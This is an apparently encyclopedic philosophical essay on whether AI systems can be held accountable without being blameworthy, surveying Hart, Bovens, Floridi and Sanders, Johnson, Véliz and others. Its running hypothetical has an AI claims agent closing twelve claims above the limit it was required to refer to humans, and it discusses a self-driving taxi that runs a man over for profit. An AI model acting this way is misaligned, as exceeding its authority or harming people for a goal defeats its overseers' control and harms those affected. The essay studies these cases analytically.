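# Accountability without blameworthiness for artificial agents

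## What it means to hold an AI system to account without blaming it

Accountability without blameworthiness is a position in the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. Its defenders think it can make sense to hold an AI system to a standard, require it to account for what it has done, judge it, and then correct, modify or withdraw it, even if the system could never deserve blame.

AI systems now do jobs in which a human who broke a rule would have to explain it to somebody. Yet most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), would not call present computers moral agents if that meant holding them morally responsible. Separating accountability from blame might allow people to explain and judge what an AI system does without treating it as guilty. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders put forward an early version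 of this separation in 2004, and some lawyers and AI developers have since taken up related ideas. Whether the separation works depends a good deal on what "accountable" means, and writers on responsibility use the word in incompatible ways.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to handle claims. The agent must pass every claim above 5,000 euros to a human, but it closes twelve such claims itself.

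### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who is responsible for the twelve closed claims can have several answers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this kind of ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and labels in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which Hart called role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the normal capacities of an adult. The courts found him responsible for the deaths, and Hart's narrator held him morally responsible for them. Hart called both of these liability-responsibility.

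The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. This was probably a bad excuse, but he used the word correctly, because storms can cause things. Nobody in this debate denies that the insurance agent is responsible for the closures in the same causal sense. Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an outcome without having the powers needed to be morally responsible for it.

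Hart used "role-responsibility" for the duties that come with a distinct place in an organisation, but he understood "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering expedition agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. He did not think every duty was a responsibility, however. If an officer orders a soldier to pick up a single piece of litter, the soldier has a duty to do it, but it hardly seems one of his responsibilities. Hart tentatively suggested that responsibilities are fairly complex or extensive duties that demand care and attention over a long period. The insurance agent's rule is hard to classify on this account, because it applies to every claim for as long as the agent is in service but requires only one simple act each time. If an AI system can have duties at all, this one is a role duty, which the agent has because of its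 position.

Role duties are prospective, which means they concern what an agent must do or prevent from now on. The courts in Hart's story were concerned with retrospective responsibility, which is responsibility for something that has already happened. People easily confuse the two in everyday speech. "What is a person responsible for?" may be about who was at fault when something went wrong or, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a parent's duties towards a child.

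Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, use a list of senses of responsibility built around this difference. They define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, they treat "seeing to it" as partly supervision. The responsible person makes sure that some process will produce the result, checks on it from time to time, and steps in when it looks likely to fail. A duty, by contrast, typically concerns a specific act. By this distinction, the insurance agent has at most a duty to refer the claim, while the insurer has the forward-looking responsibility to see to it that humans decide the large claims. An insurer that never checked on the referrals would have failed in that responsibility even if the agent had referred every one.

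Van de Poel and Sand distinguish accountability, blameworthiness and liability for things already done. An accountable agent is obliged to account for what happened, or at least for its own part in it. A blameworthy agent is a proper target of blame. A liable agent is obliged to put things right, for instance by paying compensation.

They illustrate the difference between accountability and blameworthiness with a slap. Suppose you are talking to someone and suddenly slap her in the face. She may demand to know why. If it turns out that the slap was caused by a seizure, blaming you would be a mistake, but her question was still in order. On their view, she needs only a reasonable suspicion that you were in control to ask it, whereas blaming you requires that you really were. Similarly, in the insurance case, suppose the claims software had passed on some sums in pounds without stating the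 currency, so that claims worth slightly more than 5,000 euros appeared to fall below the limit. The insurer would still have been right to ask for an explanation.

The slap example gives only partial support to the proposal about AI, because it involves someone who is usually open to blame but has an excuse for one act. Van de Poel and Sand say that by asking her question, the other person treats you as a moral agent, someone who normally controls their actions and is responsible for them. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions, which cover agents from whom nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour. AI systems may be permanently exempt as a class. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped most later work on blame, wrote that people take an "objective attitude" towards exempt agents, regarding them as something to manage, handle, cure or train.

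### Accountability as a relation to a forum

A different meaning of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to find out whether officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable at all. He complained that the term had become a dustbin for good intentions, used to praise institutions as open, fair or responsive. He proposed a narrower definition whose conditions a researcher could check. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

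The actor can be an individual or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. A court can call an official to account without having delegated anything to that official, so the forum need not be the actor's boss. The obligation may be formal or informal, as with a press conference.

Account-giving usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, and after a failure it often has to explain and justify its conduct too. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum judges, and consequences may follow. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. They only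 need to be possible, so a forum that approves of what it hears doesn't have to do anything.

He deliberately chose "consequences" over "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose formal sanctions but still gets results, and some forums hand out rewards. Consequences can also come indirectly, as when auditors expose waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. In the insurance case, the people who review the twelve claims and the engineers who change the agent might likewise work in different departments or companies.

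This definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. Transparency does not qualify, because publishing information does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. If the insurer stored a complete log of the agent's decisions but nobody had the job of reading it, the agent would be transparent but not accountable. Consultation does not qualify either, because people give their opinions before a decision is made, whereas an account is given afterwards. Bovens does accept that people act differently when they expect to have to explain themselves later.

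Bovens's conditions for accountability don't include blame, desert, guilt or resentment. This makes his definition attractive to anyone who wants to hold machines accountable without treating them as guilty. But he wrote it for officials and public bodies, and some of his wording reflects that. He writes that the actor must *feel* obliged to come forward. An organisation presumably meets this condition through the people in it. It is far from obvious what would allow a claims-handling program to meet it.

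In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the forum definition to AI and finds a medieval model for it in Magna Carta, under which the English barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to hold the king to his promises. Kun insists that there is no accountability without the last stage, the sanction. He also adds a step that Bovens leaves out, an update to the AI system after the sanction, because in his view the purpose of accountability is better future behaviour, and reward and punishment are only tools for getting it. This fits the AI proposal well. But Kun's forum often puts its questions about the AI to a responsible party, such as the developer, who is then the actor in Bovens's sense. Much talk of "accountable AI" is about people answering for their machines, whereas the proposal examined here puts the machine itself in the actor's place.

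### The same word for blame

In moral philosophy, "accountability" has a nearly opposite use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever they do out of their real values. She argued that such theories ignore how people came by those values, and that a terrible childhood may affect whether they are responsible. Watson replied in 1996 by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. In the sense of *attributability*, an act belongs to an agent because it expresses the agent's own aims, values or character. In the sense of *accountability*, other people demand certain conduct of the agent and respond adversely when they do not get it. Adverse treatment raises questions of fairness, so a person's cruelty may be fully attributable to him even though his upbringing is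 a reason not to hold him accountable for it. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy summarises Watson's idea by saying that someone is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction her for it.

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third sense of responsibility, *answerability*, which means that others can properly demand an agent's reasons for what it did. His later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, matches each sense to something people assess in each other. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book lists these as character (attributability), judgment (answerability) and regard for others (accountability). An agent may be responsible in one sense but not another.

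For Shoemaker, to hold someone to account "is precisely to sanction that person", and showing resentment already counts as a sanction. Two stories about a married couple show how he distinguishes accountability from answerability. In the first, George misses Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least. He is merely answerable for this, and she ends up quietly disappointed in him. In the second, he is accountable for having several affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him when she discovers them.

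The AI proposal contradicts itself when stated in this vocabulary. Philosophers influenced by Strawson commonly take blameworthiness to mean being a fitting target of resentment or a similar emotion. If an agent is accountable for a wrong in Watson's or Shoemaker's sense, others may fairly resent or sanction it for that wrong, so it cannot also be beyond all blame.

"Answerable" may be the safer word on Shoemaker's account, but not on Smith's. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to his article with the same main title, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Suppose Martha loses patience and says she doesn't like carnations. On Shoemaker's account, George might then seem to have become accountable, even though nothing about him or his conduct has changed. Smith thinks the affairs deserve a harsher response because they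 are worse, not because they involve a second type of responsibility. For her, to be answerable for something is to be open to moral criticism if it breaks a moral norm, and blame always contains at least an implicit demand for justification. If she is right, a machine that really owed people its reasons would also be open to moral criticism, so calling it answerable would bring back the question of blame that the proposal was meant to avoid.

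The philosophers' usage also appears in writing about AI. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) apply Shoemaker's three senses to systems that explain their decisions after making them. They set attributability aside because it evaluates character. They treat accountability as close to blameworthiness, and they worry that people will see a system that offers reasons as something to blame. A reader who missed this change of meaning would see Kun recommending accountable AI as a protection and Lima and colleagues treating it as a danger.

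Floridi and Sanders use the word in yet another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible because it can be the source of good or evil, much as a search-and-rescue dog can. This requires less than Bovens's definition does, since a dog can do good or harm and be corrected by its owner but can't explain its actions to anyone.

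From here on, "accountability" means a relation in which a standard binds an agent, the agent must give an account to a forum, and the agent faces consequences after judgement. This is close to Bovens's definition, but it lists the standard separately because a forum without one would have nothing to judge by. Where Watson, Shoemaker, or Floridi and Sanders use the word differently, the text marks the use as theirs. This definition removes the contradiction, but it cannot show that a machine can be the agent in such a relation, or that calling it to account would be more than what Strawson calls managing and training.

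### What the insurance case leaves open

The twelve closures broke the rule about 5,000 euros. Following that rule may have been the agent's own duty, or it may always have been the insurer's duty, which the insurer used the agent to carry out.

Holding the agent to account also involves deciding who may ask why it acted as it did. A supervisor at the insurer seems an obvious candidate, but a customer whose claim the agent refused has more at stake, and a regulator may also have an interest.

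It is harder to say what would count as an answer. The agent could produce a fluent paragraph about each claim that has little to do with how it reached the decision. A log of its steps might be accurate but still not justify the decision.

The insurer could respond in milder or more drastic ways. *Correction* changes the agent's instructions or permissions, for example by taking away its permission to close large claims. *Modification* changes the system itself, by retraining or re-engineering it, and *withdrawal* takes it out of use. This raises the questions of which response twelve wrongly closed claims would warrant, who should decide, and what gives them the right to do so.

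And who else must answer? Somebody gave the agent the technical ability to close claims that it had no authority to close.

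## The original argument: a source of good or evil that cannot be blamed

Floridi and Sanders came to artificial agents through a question about evil. Philosophers traditionally separate moral evil, which people produce (war, torture, psychological cruelty), from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), Floridi and Sanders argued that autonomous programs on computer networks had revealed a new class of hybrid cases. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) turned to the programs themselves and argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders call this subject "mind-less morality". Floridi later restated the argument alone in *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (2014).

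### Agents at a level of abstraction

The argument begins with a method from computer science. Floridi imagines three people talking about an object they never name. Anne, who may buy it, mentions an anti-theft device and a single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed the engine is not original. Carole, an economist, thinks the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and each person describes it using a different set of features.

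Floridi defines a *level of abstraction* as a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a defined range of values, plus a statement of the feature it stands for. He holds that the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until someone fixes the level. Some answers are still better than others, he argues, because people can compare levels, for instance by how informative they are or how well they fit the data.

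At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that starts a change, which includes earthquakes as well as people. Three further conditions exclude earthquakes. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can alter the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to an observer to learn. A hospital thermostat that reads the patients' condition and adjusts the heating is interactive but fails the other two conditions. A thermostat that could also revise its own criteria for running would be an agent. A company is also an agent at a suitable level of abstraction. The insurer's claims agent takes in claims and works through them unprompted, and it would be adaptable if the claims it handled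 changed how it handled later ones.

An agent is a *moral* agent if and only if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi asks the reader to imagine watching two agents, H and W, on a hospital's security camera. Both respond to the patient, act on their own and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine. Floridi argues that a viewer who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

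### Goals, intentions and freedom

A sceptic will say that the camera does not record whatever makes the human a moral agent. Having goals is the easiest candidate to rule out, because programs can pursue goals too, so adding goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables would not distinguish H from W.

The objection about intentions is harder to answer. Floridi replies partly that nobody can count on having access to an agent's mental states, so an analysis should rest on what people can observe. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, find this weak. They point out that nobody directly feels another person's pain either, yet pain has a basic place in moral judgement. They seem right that a feature can matter even if it is hard to detect. But Floridi has another reply that does not depend on detection. A consequentialist,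 who judges conduct by its results, would still count human beings as sources of good and harm if they all turned out to be zombies without feelings or intentions. On this view, intentions matter later, when someone asks whether the source of the harm was also responsible for it.

Floridi says that artificial agents already have as much freedom as the argument needs, because they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This assumes that programs make choices, which is part of what the sceptic doubts. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson presses this doubt in *Computer systems* (2006). She sets out five conditions that action theory usually places on an action and finds that computers plausibly meet four of them. For example, a computer can produce an outward event, and that event can harm somebody. Computers fail the remaining condition, that the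 event must come from mental states that include an "intending to act", which in humans arises from freedom. She allows that some programs may be non-deterministic, but says nobody can know whether they are so in the way that matters morally.

Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, which makes her condition hard to apply. A defender of Floridi and Sanders can also accept everything she says about freedom, since they never claimed that machines are free in the sense that would make them blameworthy.

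### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi thinks the only strong objection is that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does. He agrees that it cannot, and writes that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous. But he distinguishes identifying the source of a good or evil action from evaluating whether that source deserves praise or blame. His opponent thinks the identification is empty without the evaluation, so "moral agent" may as well mean "morally responsible agent". Floridi answers that this reduces all talk of what ought to happen to assigning responsibility, which he calls a juridical fallacy.

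Floridi supports the distinction with three cases. Good parents tell a small child when it has done something wrong, long before the child is a responsible agent. Someone may object that the child is at least becoming responsible, so he turns to search-and-rescue dogs. These dogs save lives, and people reward them for it, but to them the search is a game. The last case is Oedipus, who tried to avoid killing his father and did not mean to marry his mother. Floridi considers him the source of these evils but not responsible for them, and thinks this is what makes the story tragic.

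For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is accountable if it is the source of good or evil. To be responsible, it must be accountable and also have the right intentional states.

The cases differ in how well they support the idea that a machine can be a source of good or evil without being open to blame. Oedipus is an ordinary adult with an excuse, much like the person whose seizure causes a slap. He can understand what he has done, and in the play he reacts with horror. Parents correct a child partly so that it will become responsible. Only the dog resembles a machine that will never be a candidate for blame, and its case shows only that people can truly say a dog did some good. Very few people would deny that a program can do harm in the same sense.

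Floridi has a practical reason for naming the machine as the source. Teams write software, managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers', and much of a product may consist of bought-in components of uncertain origin. Maintenance keeps changing the product for years. If only an individual human can be accountable, the search for that person may never end, and people may blame somebody for the harm merely because they need a culprit. He thinks that accepting the program itself as a moral source would stop the search.

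### Measuring good and evil

To judge the source, Floridi and Sanders propose a *threshold function*, which takes the values of the observables at a chosen level and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance for this value in advance. The agent is morally good as long as the value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if any of its actions makes the value exceed it.

An email filter makes a convenient example. Let *b* be the number of legitimate messages it blocks, *p* the number of unwanted messages it lets through, and *n* the number of messages it handles. The threshold function can then be the error rate:

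*f* = (*b* + *p*) / *n*

If the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that makes 15 errors in 1,000 messages (1.5 per cent) is morally good, and one that makes 31 (3.1 per cent) is morally evil. The 2001 paper treated any misfiltered message as bad, but Floridi came to think a fixed percentage was more realistic for a program that keeps learning.

People have to make several decisions before they can calculate the error rate, including how many messages to count before checking it. If the filter with 31 errors makes only 9 in its next 1,000 messages, someone who checks once, after 2,000 messages, will find an error rate of exactly 2 per cent and no breach. Someone who checks after every message will find almost any filter in breach, because a single error in the first 49 messages puts the rate above 2 per cent. The formula also gives a blocked job offer the same weight as an advertisement that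 slips through. A better function could weight them differently, but someone would have to choose the weights. Floridi accepts that people set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement, so the number reflects a moral decision that the filter has no part in making.

"Evil" is also a strong word for what the function detects. One of Floridi's examples is a commercial computer game in which the program plays against the customer. In his account, the program behaves unethically if it still loses after a sufficient learning period, because customers would then win too easily and the game might fail in the market. Most people would call that a defective product. The hospital thermostat is a more convincing moral case because it affects patients. Its threshold function measures the distance between their actual and desired well-being, but the mathematics is much the same as in the game.

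### Three steps of censure

Once an agent has crossed the threshold, Floridi proposes to deal with it directly instead of looking for its creator. Human societies respond to wrongdoing with mild social censure, with isolation and, at the extreme, with capital punishment. He sets out a parallel scale for machines:

1. monitoring and modification, which he glosses as "maintenance";
2. removal to a disconnected part of the "infosphere", his word for the whole environment of information;
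3. deletion without a backup.

He notes that antivirus programs already apply a similar scale of responses when they repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. He also suggests that it may be time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents, as societies once had to create police forces and courts for people.

The standards could come from existing professional codes. Floridi reviews the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, and finds that nearly all of its 16 ethical guidelines could form part of a program's specification. The duty to improve public understanding of computing may not fit, but he is not sure it is reasonable to expect this of human engineers either. The code treats violations as inconsistent with membership, so the equivalent for machines would need a register from which somebody could remove an offending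 program.

### The machine that stops being an agent

One of Floridi's own examples is a problem for the theory. In 1961 Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has one box for each of about 300 board positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads drawn for its moves. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four. After enough games Menace no longer loses.

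Someone who watches a single game sees that Menace is interactive and autonomous but cannot tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. A third observer, who can see inside the boxes and has read the manual, sees that what looked like a change in the rules is only a change in the number of beads, made according to a fixed rule. At this level, Floridi says, Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

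If only agents can be accountable, accountability appears to depend on what the observer doesn't know. Two identical email filters would differ morally if one company published its code and the other kept it secret. Floridi comes close to accepting this when he writes that the moral accountability of artificial agents became critical only with downloadable programs whose code the user cannot see. This is awkward for anyone who wants to hold machines accountable, because a competent investigator would want to examine how the machine works, and on this theory it would stop counting as an agent once the investigator understood it.

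The best reply is that a level of abstraction is a choice of what to attend to and need not reflect ignorance. A person who knows exactly how the beads work can still choose to study the tournament. If a sufficiently detailed description could remove agency, human beings might lose theirs too. Floridi mentions the view that science will one day model a person as an automaton with known states and rules, and few people would conclude from such a model that nobody had ever been an agent. When he introduces adaptability, he also remarks that it may follow from the other two conditions if the rules are a visible part of the agent's internal state. That remark is hard to reconcile with his verdict on Menace, and the theory would probably be stronger without the verdict.

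But if ignorance does not settle which level to use, something else must. Johnson and Miller (2008) attack the theory on this point in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report their argument, morality already belongs to a particular level with its own concepts and criteria, so anyone who moves to another level to admit machines as moral agents needs an independent reason. Without one, the argument begs the question. Floridi does say that levels can be ranked by how well they serve a purpose, and he could add that the filter's observable behaviour matters most for the purpose of stopping harm. This would justify looking closely at the filter, but it would not obviously justify calling it a moral agent.

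Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri make a related objection, that Floridi slips from "this is a moral agent at some level of abstraction" to "this really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind. Floridi would answer that he never said it had one, and that nothing is an agent independently of a level of abstraction. They disagree about whether agency is a fact independent of our descriptions or something a useful description can confer.

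Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, comparing the user's view of a program with its designer's. They picture the program as controlled by a table. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can distinguish it from a human agent. It is therefore not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. They conclude that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the program can rewrite its whole table and meets every condition Floridi and Sanders set.

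Floridi agrees with that last conclusion, so it is less damaging than it looks. He writes that the people who create artificial agents are responsible for them, and he describes the ethics he wants as one of "creative stewardship". But the conclusion conflicts with his hope of ending the search for a responsible individual. If designers remain strongly responsible no matter how much the program has changed itself, there is still good reason to look for them.

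### A part of what people do

Johnson's second argument does not depend on any view about freedom. She argues that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency because they separate the machine from the people who design and use it. For example, a landmine may kill a child many years after a battle. The mine needs no human help to explode at that moment, but it would be a mistake to think of it as a natural object like a falling rock. A designer gave it its function, soldiers put it in that field, and the child's death resulted from designer, user and artefact together.

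Johnson extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns which technique works best on each kind of machine. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns as somebody programmed it to learn, and people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk.

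This objection is stronger than the one about intentions because it concerns the theory's own question of where the harm comes from. A defender of the theory must reply that a source of harm need not be the only source. A company also exists only because people created it and act through it, and Floridi counts companies as agents. Johnson herself allows moral analysis to focus on any one of the three, including the behaviour of the computer system. So she can accept that people should examine the worm and judge it harmful, but she will not accept that it acted alone.

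Johnson returned to the subject with Merel Noorman in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). They separate three senses in which people call an artefact an agent: it has effects, it performs tasks on someone's behalf, or it has the kind of autonomy that grounds moral standing. They accept the first two and reject the third. A writer who hires a literary agent hands over tasks and some responsibility, and can later ask the agent to explain her decisions, whereas people hand over only tasks to artefacts. If the hands of a clock run backwards, its owner says it is malfunctioning, not that it is irresponsible.

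People sometimes give an artefact latitude even when they care how it behaves. An insurer that lets a program decide claims, for example, cares a great deal about how it decides. Johnson and Noorman's account is dated in assuming that people leave an artefact's behaviour open only where they do not care how it varies, as with a clock that is a few milliseconds off. Still, giving the program latitude does not imply that it takes on any responsibility along with the task. Johnson and Noorman's distinction also helps to clarify the theory of Floridi and Sanders, whose "accountable" agent is mainly an agent in the sense of having effects. Johnson and Noorman could accept nearly all of the theory's claims about such agents while denying that those claims give the agents any moral standing.

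Several critics therefore accept the observation but would replace the word "agent". Philip Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts that have moral implications "moral factors" rather than agents. Alexis Fritz and colleagues argued in 2020 that "moral agent" should apply only to humans, because otherwise people lose sight of the difference between human responsibility and what a computer causes. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri likewise grant artificial systems a "moral role", citing as one example a car system that urges the driver to fasten the seat belt, which affects how people behave without understanding anything about safety. They anticipate the objection that this view is prejudiced in favour of humans, and reply that the concept of action itself links agency to mind, since an event is an action only if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions explain it.

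Floridi can answer that he already separates humans from machines by distinguishing responsibility from accountability. He can also say that "factor" is too weak a word for something that learns and changes its own conduct, because it would apply equally to a speed bump. Still, his three steps of censure don't require the word "agent", since an engineer can monitor, disconnect or delete a moral factor too.

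Floridi says that re-engineering an artificial agent to stop it causing evil is no more a punishment than building higher banks for a river that floods. He means to show that people can act against a source of harm without blaming it. But nobody holds rivers accountable, so a critic can reply that [correcting a machine is only maintenance].

An email filter differs from a river because people build it to meet a standard, can measure its conduct against that standard, and can change it if it falls short. Floridi and Sanders therefore supply two parts of accountability to a forum, the standard and the consequences, but leave out the agent's account of its conduct. The insurer could compare the twelve closed claims with a tolerance of zero, find a breach and disconnect the agent without anyone asking it why it had closed them.

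## Whether AI systems can deserve blame

Floridi treated it as obvious that nobody could sensibly blame an artificial agent. The proposal for accountability without blameworthiness assumes the same, but some philosophers now reject that assumption. Others accept it for reasons that, if correct, might also rule out accountability.

### Control, knowledge and understanding

Most accounts of moral responsibility hold, roughly, that people are to blame for something only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Kiener calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition in *AI and Responsibility*.

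The insurer's claims agent seems to meet the control condition in an everyday sense if it had the means to refer the twelve claims to a human and had referred hundreds of others. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such appearances are misleading. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities. Keshet holds that this process involves no choice, and that moral responsibility requires an agent that has commitments and attributes its actions to itself.

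Keshet is right that randomness does not supply control, since nobody gains control over a decision by rolling dice. But a low-level description of a language model cannot settle whether the model makes choices, because a description of neurons firing also leaves out choosing. The demand for commitments is harder for the claims agent to meet. It may follow the 5,000-euro limit only because that limit appears in its instructions, and might follow a 50,000-euro limit just as readily.

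Whether the agent knew what it was doing depends on the case. When the claims software left out the currency, the agent could not tell that the claims were over the limit. If the correct sums and the rule were both in the text it was processing, it had that information, in whatever sense a program can have information.

A blameworthy agent must usually also be able to tell what matters morally in a situation. In *Language Model Moral Competence*, the research group MINT describes an experiment using new scenarios whose morally relevant features were buried among irrelevant details. Several language models did significantly worse than humans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, became much worse at identifying the features that mattered. MINT suggests that standard tests may remove the need for much of the moral reasoning by picking out those features in advance. Newer models may well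 do better.

Better scores would still leave doubt about whether language models understand the moral questions they answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this doubt using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge. A model's good answers to moral questions do not show that it has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. Its bad answers do not prove that it lacks understanding either, because competent speakers also make mistakes.

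The claims agent might therefore meet modest versions of these conditions and still lack whatever makes blame appropriate. Much of the disagreement is about whether blame also requires the capacity to feel or the capacity for good or ill will.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines how such creatures would behave morally. They would give to charity or betray their friends, but would never feel compassion or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because algorithms help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail although there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm. Her argument that neither can be a moral agent comes down to four premises:

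1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and not merely in line with them.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires caring about other people's interests and understanding what it means to harm them.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care and understand in this way.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. Véliz says that the person's aching arms are an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She thinks people can respond to a pain they have never felt if they know enough about pain in general, as when someone who has never given birth sympathises with a woman in labour. But she does not think that feeling is sufficient. Psychopaths feel pain, yet she agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, since moral reasons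 do not move them as moral reasons.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. This is reasonable for her examples, which include chess programs and systems that find vulnerable people to target with advertisements for poor-quality colleges. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That remark now looks dated, because a user can often change what a language-model agent does by explaining why its plan would hurt somebody. Véliz could answer that the explanation is just one more instruction, written in ordinary language. To defend that answer, she would need the premise that caring and understanding depend on feeling.

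Semler (2025) disputes that premise in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler agrees that moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons and understand morality, but argues that a being without any experiences could do both. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief does not feel like anything. Desires do not have to be felt either. Thea can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and can want to share her knowledge, without any sensation of wanting. Some concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, also do not seem to depend on sensations. Semler does think a moral agent needs "access consciousness", which means that the contents of its mental states are available for uses such as memory and reasoning, but a zombie would have that too.

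Kaitlyn and Thea are people with feelings, however, so the examples make it plausible only that particular beliefs and desires need not feel like anything. Semler wants the stronger conclusion that a moral agent need never feel anything at all. Véliz could reply that Thea would not care about teaching if nothing had ever mattered to her.

Véliz's premise is most convincing for cruelty, because a being that had never felt pain would miss much of what is wrong with causing it. It is less convincing for the twelve closed claims, where the agent exceeded its authority. It seems possible to understand what authority is without ever having suffered, though perhaps not to understand why a customer should mind.

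### Ill will without feelings

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems, existing or soon to exist, can deserve blame in Watson's attributability sense even if they feel nothing. For example, if Babila steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you, it is fitting to think her cruel and to disapprove of what she did. Altehenger and colleagues count this judgement and disapproval together as blame. Such blame need not include resentment or indignation, and it does not imply that Babila deserves punishment.

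Their main example compares Travis, a human taxi driver, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi. Travis cares only about profit and has learned that breaking traffic rules pays when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He cannot drive around the man, and stopping would take time, so he runs him over. Tesber has the same goal and does the same thing for the same reason. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, Tesber seems blameworthy too, unless its indifference is only a figure of speech.

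To show that it is more than that, Altehenger and colleagues use a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, agents are blameworthy for what they do if the explanation is that they desire something bad for its own sake, or that they lack such a desire for something right or good. So Tesber must be capable of having desires. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and Altehenger and colleagues go through four views:

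- If a desire is a disposition to act, Tesber has one, since it tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit.
- If a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour, Tesber's designers could have given it one.
- If having a desire means having a learning system that certain outcomes reward, a taxi that learns from its profits has one.
- If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, nobody yet knows enough about consciousness to rule it out for a machine.

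The reward-based view fits many language-model agents less well than it fits Tesber. Developers use reward signals to train a model but usually deploy it with fixed parameters, so the claims agent may have no active reward system while it handles claims. It would still have stable dispositions to act, which are enough on the first view in the list.

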